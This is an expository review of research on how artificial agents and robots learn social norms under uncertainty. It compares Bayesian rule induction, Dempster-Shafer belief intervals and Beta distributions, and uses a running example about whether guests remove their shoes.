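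The agent then planned its own routes to obey the 18 candidates with the highest odds. After one observation, 63% of its routes complied with the real rules, and it allowed itself 43% of the routes that those rules permitted. After twenty observations, the figures were 65% and 96%. It had mostly learned which routes it was avoiding needlessly, and about a third of its routes still broke a rule. It also coped well when travellers ignored the rules more often, at a rate of 30%, with figures of 67% and 85% after twenty observations. Two earlier methods, one based on sanctions and the other on what travellers avoid, inferred rules so readily that they ruled out nearly every permitted route. The comparison may favour the Bayesian method somewhat, since the researchers wrote the real rules in the format that method uses.

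An agent that always obeys 18 rules would obey 18 even in a society that had none. Cranefield and colleagues could have had the agent obey only the candidate rules that were more likely than "no norms", but the result would have depended on the prior odds, which they set at 0.5 for every candidate and called arbitrary. Giving every candidate the same prior odds doesn't affect their ranking, but the value chosen affects how much evidence the agent needs to conclude that a rule exists.

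Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, chose the prior more carefully. They gave "no norm" a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest among rules generated by a grammar, with short and general rules more likely than long and specific ones. The grammar also removed the need for a finite list of rules, because the program searched it at random, guided by how well each rule explained the observed behaviour. They tested the program on a simulated robot arm that sorted blocks into zones. The hidden norm was that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, though square blocks could always go in zone 3. This rule or an equivalent one came out as the most probable as long as the robot disregarded the norm no more than a quarter of the time. When the robot disregarded it more often, "no norm" was sometimes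 a better explanation.

### Assuming that everyone follows the same rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume all other agents pursue their own interests but know and follow the same set of rules. This assumption lets an agent combine evidence from many individuals without working out what each one believes. If an agent walks past a ripe apple on another agent's land, it gives up a reward, which suggests a rule against taking the apple.

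The agents lived in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river. Apples grew back more slowly as the river became polluted, and agents could clean it. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including one that required "cleaners" to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty and one that required "farmers" to pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer considered 68 possible rules, giving each a probability of 0.05.

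The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards and punishments had needed millions. It failed mainly on the farmers' duty to pay cleaners, to which it gave an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them, and when the farmers failed, the newcomer tended to conclude that they had no such duty.

The newcomer also learned many rules that did not exist. By the end, it gave a probability of at least 0.95 to 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it rated that highly were real. A well-calibrated agent would have been right about at least 95% of them. The prior of 0.05 for each of the 68 rules was not too high, since it implied an average of 3.4 real rules, fewer than there were. One cause was that some behaviour never occurred, for reasons unrelated to any rule. The agents kept the river clean,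 so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and inferred that moving was then forbidden. An assistant that had only visited a house in dry weather might similarly infer a ban on umbrellas. Another cause was that the newcomer updated each rule separately, so evidence for one rule also counted in favour of others that overlapped with it.

Once an agent has a probability for each rule, it must decide which rules to obey. Ideally, it would consider every possible set of rules and weigh the cost of breaking them by the set's probability, but 68 rules can form about 300 billion billion sets. Oldenburg and Tan used two shortcuts:

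- **Thresholding.** The agent obeys every rule whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the rest.
- **Sampling.** The agent draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

In the shoes example, an agent using thresholding would keep its shoes on after seeing two visitors take theirs off, because 0.90 is below the threshold. Starting from the newcomer's prior of 0.05, it would need to see six such visitors in a row to reach 0.95, or eight if one other visitor had kept their shoes on. An agent using sampling would take off its shoes nine times in ten at 0.90, and a little more than half the time at 0.56. This lets it try out doubtful rules, but a host might wonder why the same guest behaves differently from visit to visit. Neither shortcut accounts for the fact that taking off one's shoes needlessly has very little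 downside, though other rules for acting under doubt would.

Oldenburg and Tan tested whether rules would persist after the agents who knew them had died. They gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. Prohibitions, such as one against picking too many apples, persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to a single role, so newcomers saw few examples of it. Sampling probably made this worse, because an agent halfway through cleaning the river would stop if its next sample of rules left out the duty to clean, leaving the others with even fewer examples to learn from.

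Groups that started without any rules also developed some. An agent would try out a possible rule, the others would take this as evidence that the rule existed, and eventually they all followed it. Many of these rules were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Two unsure guests could create a shoes-off rule in the same way if each took off their shoes at the door because the other seemed about to.

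### Language models that write down norms

A language model can record a rule as an ordinary sentence, so nobody has to supply a list or a grammar. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether six small models could improve such notes through experience. The researchers wrote 1,264 scenarios based on norms from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scenario, the small model had to get something from a character played by a larger model. The character would grant it only if the small model followed a local norm that nobody had explained. The larger model scored the conversation 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for violating it. Human evaluators agreed with 92% of the scores in a sample.

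In the most successful version, the model reread the conversation, checked how its reputation score had changed and wrote down the norms it inferred, such as presenting business cards with both hands. It consulted these notes in later conversations. Over repeated encounters, this raised each of the six models' average scores by 0.10 to 0.22 compared with the same model without notes. The best one, Gemma4-E4B, went from 0.13 to 0.34. Most of the improvement came by the second encounter. Updating the notes after every turn worked less well and lowered the scores of both Llama models, probably because they reacted to details that didn't matter.

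In a repeated encounter, the model always received its notes on the same scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering a particular conversation. New scenarios are a fairer test, and there the gains from notes were 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, the two models tested. Larger and smaller models from the same family mostly inferred norms about equally well, but the larger ones generally scored higher, so the smaller ones' main difficulty seems to have been following the norms they had written down.

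The notes also had no probabilities. Liu and colleagues did not let the models delete notes, so a norm inferred from one misunderstood conversation stayed in memory beside norms that many conversations supported. An agent could attach a probability to each sentence and update it as Cranefield and colleagues' agent did, but it would first have to notice the evidence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that language models are poor at learning hidden rules. They placed each model as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting, where an arbitrary rule applied and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of practice, the model had to complete tasks without breaking the rule. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time, but 91% when told the rule, so its main difficulty was learning the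 rule rather than obeying it.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that a rule barred everyone from moving within six squares of someone from another group. It watched others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept this belief until it was penalised itself. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a single such move without a penalty would have divided the odds that the rule existed by 50. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success rate from 0 to 14% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

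### Common conduct and required conduct

The shoes calculation assumed that the assistant knew how often visitors take off their shoes when there is no rule. Suppose instead that it gives a probability of 0.5 to a rule, 0.25 to a household where 90% of visitors take off their shoes out of habit, and 0.25 to one where 30% do. After two visitors take off their shoes, the probability of a rule is 0.64. More visitors doing the same can never raise it above 0.67, because the rule and the 90% habit predict the same conduct. To distinguish them, the assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as the host's reaction to someone who keeps their shoes on.

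People don't always distinguish between the two either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said that it was not allowed. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people considered 150 kinds of everyday behaviour. How common a behaviour is therefore gives a good first estimate of how appropriate people consider it, though the estimate can be wrong.

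Paying attention to sanctions helps, though not always enough. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, some newcomers had a component that compared messages the group had accepted with messages it had refused. These newcomers copied fewer of the group's unenforced quirks than the others did, but they still copied some.

### Silence, rebukes and priors

If violations and sanctions carry most of the information, an agent will learn slowly among well-behaved people. Oren and Meneguzzi call learning from violations difficult, if not impossible, when most agents comply (*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, 2020). Li and colleagues avoided the problem by making sure that at least one character broke the rule in every practice session, but at a real dinner party there may be no violation to learn from.

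Hosts are also less likely than simulated agents to object when someone breaks a rule. Suppose a guest walks in with shoes on and the host says nothing. If hosts rebuked 99% of the violations they noticed, this silence would divide the odds of a rule against shoes by 50. If they rebuked only 10%, it would reduce those odds by a tenth. An assistant that expected hosts to speak up would wrongly conclude from a host's polite silence that shoes were allowed.

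A rebuke can be hard to interpret too. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky et al., 2021) gives the example of a car horn, which may express disapproval or warn of danger. A host who calls out "careful!" as a guest steps onto the carpet may only mean that it is wet. Observers can disagree even about an unmistakable punishment. According to *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025), punishment sometimes teaches people a norm and sometimes makes them doubt the punisher's legitimacy, and people can reach these opposite interpretations rationally.

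With so little evidence, the prior matters a great deal. The shoes example started at an arbitrary 0.5. If the assistant had started at 0.24, the share of hosts in the YouGov poll who preferred shoes off, the same three visitors would have left it at 0.29 instead of 0.56. A hundred visitors would make the difference unimportant, but a guest at the door may see only two or three. Polls cover few rules, and a preference for short rules doesn't help the assistant judge whether a rule is more likely to be about shoes or umbrellas. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using a language model to supply the prior. That prior would at least draw on a great deal of text about human customs, but it would also include the model's errors about them.

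### When there is no shared rule

Suppose two people share a house, and only one of them wants shoes off. That person's guests take off their shoes and the other's keep them on. If the assistant assumes that the household has either one rule or none, each pair of guests, one from each resident, multiplies the odds of a rule by 3/7. After ten pairs, the assistant puts the probability of a rule at about 0.0002, although one of the residents has one.

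Observing more visitors would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. With the figures in this example, the probability approaches 1 if more than about 64% of visitors take off their shoes and 0 if fewer do. If 60% of visitors took off their shoes at one house and 70% did at another, the assistant would become almost certain that only the second house had a rule, even though the real difference might be that one resident had more friends than the other.

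The assistant could avoid this by keeping a separate probability for each resident, but it would need to know whose guests it was watching. In larger groups, it would first have to discover who belongs together, a problem that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists among the research questions about learning norms. Replacing each probability with an interval would show how much evidence it was based on, but the assistant would still have to consider that the residents might disagree.

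## What does an interval say that a single probability cannot?

A probability of 0.5 for a shoes-off norm can reflect either a lack of evidence or plenty of evidence that people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the same problem with coins. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability of about 0.5. Someone holding a coin of unknown bias has no reason to favour either side, so also arrives at 0.5. Philosophers say that the evidence in both cases has the same balance, because it favours neither side, but differs in weight, which is the amount of evidence.

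If an agent without evidence divides its belief evenly, its probabilities also depend on how it lists the possible answers. An assistant that considers "required", "optional" and "forbidden" gives each a probability of one third. If it splits "optional" into "optional but appreciated" and "optional and nobody cares", its probability that the shoes must come off drops from one third to one quarter, although it has learned nothing about the house. An interval from 0 to 1 would be the same under either list.

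### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory produces such intervals. Glenn Shafer published it in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster. The theory starts with a set of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. For taking off one's shoes in a particular house, the set is {required, optional, forbidden}.

The agent then distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over the subsets of this set. Mass on {required} supports that answer alone. Mass on {required, optional} supports the claim that one of those two is right, without favouring either. Mass on the whole set supports no particular answer and represents evidence the agent lacks. The empty set gets no mass, because one of the answers must be true. If an agent puts all its mass on single answers, the result is an ordinary probability distribution.

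Two sums turn the masses into an interval for any claim *A*:

- belief: Bel(*A*) = the total mass on sets that lie entirely within *A*
- plausibility: Pl(*A*) = the total mass on sets that have at least one answer in common with *A*, which equals 1 − Bel(not *A*)

Olson and Forbus give an example of evidence that supports a set of answers. A child on a first visit to a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody reacts. Throwing shells is evidently not forbidden, but the newcomer can't tell whether it is required or optional. A guest who takes off their shoes without any reaction from the host provides evidence of the same kind. Suppose that, after seeing this and the row of shoes inside the door, the assistant has a mass of 0.3 on {required}, 0.5 on {required, optional} and 0.2 on the whole set. (These figures are invented.)

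| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Optional | 0 | 0.7 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 0.2 |
| Required or optional | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The assistant's belief in "required or optional" is larger than its belief in "required" plus its belief in "optional", which could not happen with probabilities. The difference is the 0.5 that the assistant has not divided between the two.

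Olson and Forbus read an interval of [1, 1] as true, [0, 0] as false and [0, 1] as complete ignorance. An interval such as [0.3, 1] means there is some evidence for the claim and none against it. The width of an interval is the mass that counts neither for the claim nor against it. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Franz Huber observes that this width measures how far the evidence is uninformative about a claim, and that anyone who insists on single probabilities has to hold that evidence is never uninformative about any claim.

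Somebody has to choose the masses. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) describes a flower seller on the Spanish Steps and a client who is trying to work out whether a flower is a gift. When the seller offers the flower as a gift, the model puts 0.3 on "gift" and leaves 0.7 on "gift or not". When the seller asks for money, it puts everything on "not a gift". The model also assigns 0.3 and 0.7 when the seller forces the flower on the client, although its designers note that this could be evidence either way. (To merge masses from several pieces of evidence, an agent needs a further rule, usually Dempster's rule of combination, which has difficulties of its own.)

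### An interval for each rule

In 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, proposed that an artificial agent should store every norm with an interval attached. The two ends of the interval are the belief and the plausibility that the norm applies. For a library, they give these examples:

- being quiet is obligatory: [0.9, 1]
- reading is permissible: [0.8, 0.95]
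- yelling is forbidden: [0.9, 1]
- talking is obligatory: [0, 0.3]
- talking is forbidden: [0.3, 0.6]

The centre of the interval is the agent's best estimate of whether the norm applies, and the width shows how much evidence the agent lacks. The two are easy to confuse. The intervals for "talking is obligatory" and "talking is forbidden" are both 0.3 wide and differ only in their centres, yet the paper that proposed these intervals describes the first as narrow, a sign of strong evidence, and the second as wider, a sign of little evidence.

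Their data came from two experiments that Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) describe more fully in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. In one, 100 online participants each looked at four pictures of everyday scenes and had a minute per picture to type what people are allowed, not allowed, or supposed to do there. Of those asked what was allowed in the library, 84% mentioned reading and 32% mentioned using computers.

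In the other experiment, 360 participants judged 14 actions for each scene. Seven were the actions that people had named most often for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. The library list included running, which came from the jogging path scene, and filling boxes, which came from a harvest scene. Participants considered the library's own actions permissible 99% of the time and those from other scenes 43% of the time. Over all eight scenes, the figures were 97% and 66%. So a learner that used the same list of permitted actions everywhere would often be wrong.

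The learning algorithm takes these yes-or-no answers one person at a time. At the start every interval is [0, 1]. For each answer, the algorithm updates both ends of the interval:

new belief = *p*₁ × old belief + *p*₂ × belief given this answer

new plausibility = *p*₁ × old plausibility + *p*₂ × plausibility given this answer

The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the algorithm relies on what it has already learned. If a person gives a definite answer, the belief and plausibility given that answer are both 1 for "yes" and both 0 for "no".

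Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1. A first "yes" changes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. The width falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, because every definite answer, yes or no, multiplies it by *p*₁. With the weights fixed, the width therefore depends only on how many people have answered. If *p*₂ is one thirtieth, thirty answers leave a width of (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36, whether or not the people agreed.

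### Walking from a library to a boardroom

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle then simulated two learners that observed people in a library and later in a boardroom. One always had correct information about its location. The other's location became uncertain to it as it approached the boardroom, and it counted observations near the threshold as evidence about both places. The table gives some of their final intervals.

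| Action | Share who permitted it | Learner sure of its location | Learner unsure near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
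| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

The learner with location information did well. For all ten norms on which it had data, its interval contained the share of people who had said yes, and where it had no data the interval stayed at [0, 1]. The widths of the ten intervals do not reflect how much people disagreed, though the researchers attribute the remaining uncertainty to people's imperfect agreement. Everyone permitted reading in the library and people split over talking there, yet both intervals are 0.37 wide. All ten are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, as the arithmetic above predicts.

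The unsure learner's final interval for talking in the library was narrower, with a width of 0.21, but it excluded the true figure of 42%. Its evidence about the library included some answers about the boardroom, where everyone permits talking. It was further off about walking in the library. It also produced an estimate for drinking there, which could only have come from answers about the boardroom.

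The researchers expected an agent that was unsure of its location to be less certain about the norms, but also to have narrower intervals because it would count some observations twice. Only the narrowing happened, at least where both places supplied data. They regard the simulation as a success because the algorithm captured the difference between the learners. But an agent has to act on its intervals, and the narrower ones made the learner with worse evidence appear better informed. An assistant could make the same mistake at a party that has spread from a flat onto a shared landing, where people wear shoes.

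Dempster-Shafer theory offers a remedy. A learner that is only 50% sure it is still in the library could put half of each answer's mass on the answer itself and the other half on the whole set. Such answers could never narrow its interval below 0.5, however many it collected.

The simulated "observations" were also easier to interpret than real ones, because they were survey answers about what is allowed. Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating conduct the same way, so that a person who is quiet in a library counts as endorsing a norm of quiet. But this would also count a child running in the library as endorsing running, even if the child is breaking a norm.

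### Learning by asking

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used intervals on a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed what kind of room it was in and asked the experimenter to confirm. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly, watch or walk. Ayub and Wagner limited the questions to three because long interrogations annoy people. Pepper recognised four of the five rooms that belonged to a category it already knew, and identified four of the other five as new.

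Pepper's intervals mean something different from those of the simulated learners. A single answer set an interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], which represents complete certainty. If the answer at the second room of the same kind was different, the interval widened. For example, when the experimenter said that Pepper could not talk quietly in one library but could in the other, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. A wide interval on Pepper therefore indicates conflicting answers, whereas in Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm a definite answer can only make an interval narrower.

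The two libraries may also have had different rules, each of them clear. In that case Pepper should have stored two norms, since [0, 0.5] describes neither library. The experiment can't show how often this would matter, because a single experimenter typed all the answers and took them from earlier studies of norms. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to determine how Pepper should use the intervals.

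### Learning what polite requests mean

Politeness often requires people to make requests indirectly. A customer who asks a waiter "Can you get some noodles?" is requesting noodles. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, used Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm to learn what such sentences mean in different settings. They first asked 163 people online what speakers might mean by 19 sentences about noodles, and collected 25 distinct meanings. Then 37 people in a laboratory imagined being in a restaurant or at a friend's house, either as a waiter or not, and chose among six possible meanings for each of five sentences.

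For "Can you get some noodles?", said to a waiter, 84% accepted the meaning that the speaker wants the waiter to bring some, and the algorithm's interval was [0.57, 0.84]. The meaning that the speaker wants to place an order, which 62% accepted, had an interval of [0.45, 0.72]. All six intervals were about 0.27 wide, whatever the level of agreement. Two meanings, each accepted by 43%, got slightly different intervals, [0.34, 0.61] and [0.31, 0.58], presumably because the algorithm gives later answers more weight. This weighting could be useful where norms change over time, but here it only makes the result depend on the order in which people came to the laboratory.

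Wen and colleagues then chose which rules a robot should adopt by accepting those whose interval was centred above a threshold. Of 270 candidates, 115 passed at a threshold of 0.5 and six at 0.81. They suggest that this procedure can find rules that are specific enough to the context.

Selecting rules in this way favours general ones, because fewer answers make an interval wider. A rule that ignored the setting had 74 answers, and the accepted rules of this type had intervals about 0.08 wide. A rule that mentioned either the place or the listener's job had about 37 answers and an interval about 0.27 wide. A rule that mentioned both had only 17 to 20 answers, which by the same arithmetic gives a width of about 0.5 (√0.27 ≈ 0.52). Even if every participant agreed with such a rule, its interval would be about [0.48, 1], with a centre of 0.74, below the 0.81 threshold. None of the six accepted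 rules mentions both place and job. An assistant that selected rules in this way would accept "guests take off their shoes" and reject "guests take off their shoes at this house, except when the party is in the garden", however clear the evidence for the exception.

These studies showed that an agent can learn intervals from people's answers. None compared an agent that used intervals with one that used probabilities, so they don't show that the intervals led to better conduct. Later work on robots and norms has also used other tools. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system for robots that learn social norms. The system combines language models with fuzzy logic, which represents degrees of truth rather than amounts of evidence.

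### Would a probability distribution do as well?

A defender of ordinary probability can reply that the assistant does not have to use a single number. It can spread its belief over all the possible shares of people who endorse the rule, from 0% to 100%. This is usually done with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Beta(1, 1) treats every share as equally likely. Each "yes" adds 1 to the first parameter and each "no" adds 1 to the second, so 49 of each turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(50, 50).

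Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5, because the mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. But with Beta(50, 50), the assistant is 95% sure that the share lies between about 40% and 60%, while with Beta(1, 1) the range is 2.5% to 97.5%. One more "yes" raises the mean to 0.67 if the assistant started with Beta(1, 1), but only to 0.505 if it started with Beta(50, 50). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as an appeal to resilience, because a probability that rests on a lot of evidence changes less when new evidence arrives.

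For a yes-or-no question, an interval and a Beta distribution can even carry the same information. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, give formulas that translate one into the other. If *r* people have said yes and *s* have said no, then

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

width = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

where *W* is the weight of the agent's starting assumption. With *W* set to 2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, Beta(1, 1) corresponds to [0, 1] and Beta(50, 50) to [0.49, 0.51].

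The translation also shows that [0.49, 0.51] is not a margin of error, though readers are likely to take it for one. Under Beta(50, 50), the true share has only about a 16% chance of lying within that interval. The width of 0.02 means that the starting assumption now makes up 2% of the total weight. Readers can misread intervals from Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm in the same way. The narrowest ones that Wen and colleagues obtained, from 74 answers, were about 0.08 wide, whereas a conventional 95% confidence interval around 90% agreement among 74 people is about 0.14 wide.

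Dempster-Shafer theory requires no prior probabilities, which Sarathy and colleagues, like Olson and Forbus, consider an advantage. They are right, because no prior is entirely neutral. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler about quantities that one can describe in two ways. Suppose the assistant has no idea what share of visitors take off their shoes, and treats all shares as equally likely. It could also describe this quantity as the average number of visitors for each one who takes off their shoes, which is 1 divided by the share. It then has a probability of 1/2 that this number is between one and two, but only 1/6 that it is between two and three, so treating all shares alike has committed it to a view about the number of visitors.

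But the advantage disappears once an agent uses the centre of an interval as its estimate. The interval for talking in the library, [0.27, 0.64], is centred at about 0.45. This is a weighted average of the 42% who permitted talking and an assumed 50%, where the weight on the assumed 50% is the interval's width (0.63 × 0.42 + 0.37 × 0.5). An agent that relied on centres would therefore have a prior of 0.5 for every rule, including rules that hardly any household has. A poll or a language model could supply a better prior.

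The case for intervals is stronger when the evidence itself is ambiguous. Suppose the child in the steakhouse began with a probability of one third for each status. Ruling out "forbidden" leaves one half for "required" and one half for "optional". The child did not have to decide how to split the evidence, but the even split comes entirely from the starting probabilities, and nothing in the restaurant supports it. If the child instead puts all the mass on the set {required, optional}, both answers get an interval of [0, 1], and "forbidden" gets [0, 0]. These intervals show that "forbidden" has been ruled out and that the choice between "required" and "optional" is as open as it was before.

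According to the encyclopedia, resilience cannot explain why many people would rather bet on the coin they have seen tossed a hundred times, even though the expected winnings are the same for both coins. Whether an agent should share that preference depends on how it ought to choose when it has an interval instead of a single probability, which is a separate problem.

### The cost of many rules

Three possible answers about a single rule form only seven non-empty sets that could receive mass, which any computer can handle. The number of sets grows quickly if the agent considers several rules together. Sarathy and colleagues treat each person's full list of answers as one hypothesis about which actions the community permits. For *k* rules, there are 2ᵏ such lists, so the six actions in the simulation give 64 hypotheses and the 14 actions in the experiment give 16,384. Mass can go on any set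 of hypotheses, and even 64 hypotheses form about 18 billion billion sets.

Their algorithm avoids most of this work because it updates only two numbers for each rule. A Beta distribution for each rule also needs only two numbers, so neither method takes less computation. With this shortcut, the agent loses track of how rules go together. Sarathy and colleagues wanted to represent, for example, that people who forbid talking also tend to forbid yelling. The original lists of answers contain that information, but separate intervals for talking and yelling don't. An assistant with only separate intervals could not infer from a host's remark about shoes that the host probably also minds coats on the sofa.

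### Disagreement and missing evidence

An interval has two ends, so it can in principle convey two things. Jøsang and colleagues measure them separately. What they call vacuity is the lack of evidence, and equals the width. Dissonance is the conflict within the evidence, and for a yes-or-no question their formula reduces to twice the smaller of two quantities: the belief that the rule holds and the belief that it does not. Applying this to some of the intervals above gives the following:

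| Evidence | Interval | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 |
| 49 yes, 49 no | [0.49, 0.51] | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Reading in the library, sure learner | [0.63, 1.00] | 0.37 | 0 |
| Talking in the library, sure learner | [0.27, 0.64] | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Pepper, one no and one yes | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0 |

So one interval can show both if the agent widens it only to reflect missing evidence. Pepper did not meet this condition. It had heard one "yes" and one "no", but its interval shows no conflict.

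Pepper's convention has some support in philosophy. A wide interval seems the right response to the encyclopedia's example of two equally reliable witnesses who say that a coin is biased in opposite directions, and Isaac Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided committee better than an average does. But according to the encyclopedia, an interval that widens with conflict no longer measures the weight of evidence. Agents that exchange intervals, as Sarathy and colleagues propose, would first have to agree on a convention. Otherwise, one robot could send a wide interval to report that people disagree, and another could interpret it as a lack of evidence.

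Even with a fixed convention, an interval cannot show where the disagreement lies. Suppose half the people in a town want guests to take off their shoes. Every household might be evenly divided, or half the households might all support the rule while the other half all oppose it. A large survey would produce an interval close to [0.5, 0.5] in either case.

A distribution of the share in favour within each household can distinguish the two towns. For the town of divided households, it would peak at 50%, like Beta(50, 50). For the town of unanimous households, it would be high at both ends and low in the middle, like Beta(0.1, 0.1), under which about 80% of households have either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of their members in favour. Jøsang and colleagues' formulas have no interval for this second distribution, because it would require a negative number of answers. But the assistant needs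 to know which kind of town it is in, because it can learn a unanimous household's rule by messaging any member, while in a divided household the reply depends on who answers.

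## How should conflicting statements about a norm be combined, and when should the result be rejected?

An agent that hears conflicting statements about a rule has to merge them before it can give the rule an interval. It may then find that the group clearly holds a rule that nobody ought to follow. Olson (2025) tries to solve both problems in *A Formal Theory of Norms* by merging statements with Dempster-Shafer theory and adding a few built-in moral rules that no statement can overturn.

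### What a statement shows about a belief

Olson gives the example of visiting an island whose people are called the Flarps. Karli, a friend who has moved to the island, whispers in the library that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Later, Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on their shoes. Both are giving normative testimony, meaning statements that an action is required, optional or forbidden.

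Counting such statements can mislead the visitor, because people do not always say what they believe. Olson mentions a meat-eater who calls eating animals wrong only because there are vegans in the room. A host who tells a guest not to worry about their shoes may not mean it either. Even an honest statement can fit more than one norm. Karli's words rule out "required", but they would be true whether shoes are optional or forbidden.

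Olson suggests that listeners estimate a speaker's reliability by asking how often they themselves would say what they really believed in the same situation. Most people would speak freely to a friend in a library and less freely in front of an angry boss, so Olson gives Karli a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus 0.3. Watching what speakers do would not settle how honest they are, since Demarcus might sincerely believe that everyone should wear shoes and still go barefoot.

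This may describe how people judge one another, but an artificial agent has no experience of fearing a boss. Olson calls this a "cold start" problem and leaves it unsolved. The method can also mislead people, because a blunt guest would overestimate the honesty of a polite host.

The agent then converts reliability into mass. It puts Karli's 0.9 on the set {optional, forbidden} and the remaining 0.1 on the whole set {required, optional, forbidden}. The 0.1 covers the possibility that she was not speaking her mind, in which case her statement is no evidence about the rule, so it does not count against her claim. For Demarcus's statement, the agent puts 0.3 on {required} and 0.7 on the whole set.

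### Dempster's rule of combination

To merge the two statements, the agent multiplies each of Karli's masses by each of Demarcus's and assigns each product to the answers the two sets share.

| | Karli: not required (0.9) | Karli: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus: required (0.3)** | no answer in common: 0.27 | required: 0.03 |
| **Demarcus: no information (0.7)** | not required: 0.63 | whole set: 0.07 |

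The 0.27 is the mass assigned to the case in which both speakers are reliable. Shoes cannot be both required and not required, so Dempster's rule discards this mass and divides the rest by 0.73 so that it adds up to 1. That leaves 0.863 on "not required", 0.041 on "required" and 0.096 unassigned. The interval for "not required" is therefore [0.863, 0.959].

An agent that has to act needs a verdict as well as an interval. Olson's agent accepts a claim if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The midpoint here is 0.911, so the agent accepts that the Flarps do not require shoes. It accepts neither that shoes are optional nor that they are forbidden, because each of those claims has an interval of [0, 0.959]. The visitor can still go barefoot, since that breaks no rule in either case.

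Olson proves that an agent with any threshold above one half will never accept two contradictory claims. The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary, and Olson imagines a range of personalities from gullible to sceptical.

The agent accepts Karli's claim only because the rule discards the conflict of 0.27. If the agent instead moved that 0.27 to the whole set, treating it as missing evidence, the interval would be [0.63, 0.97]. Its midpoint is 0.80, and the agent would not accept the claim.

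### The argument against priors

Bayes' theorem could also combine the statements, but it needs a prior probability, set before anyone has spoken, that the Flarps require shoes. Olson argues that nobody can supply one, because nobody can read minds. Olson and Forbus, in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, likewise ask where anyone would get a prior distribution of people's attitudes. The usual fallback is treating every answer as equally likely, which Olson considers too strong an assumption for someone who knows nothing.

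Olson also objects that probabilities must add up to 1. If, given the evidence, the probability that Demarcus thinks shoes are required is one third, the probability that he does not must be two thirds, even if nothing he did suggests that.

A Bayesian can answer that the two thirds measures the agent's remaining confidence, not the amount of evidence. A Beta distribution can record the amount of evidence separately, and polls can supply rough priors for some rules. Olson's method also relies on a guess about other people, since it lets listeners assume that others are as honest as they are. Assuming that others share their opinions about shoes is risky too, but not obviously worse.

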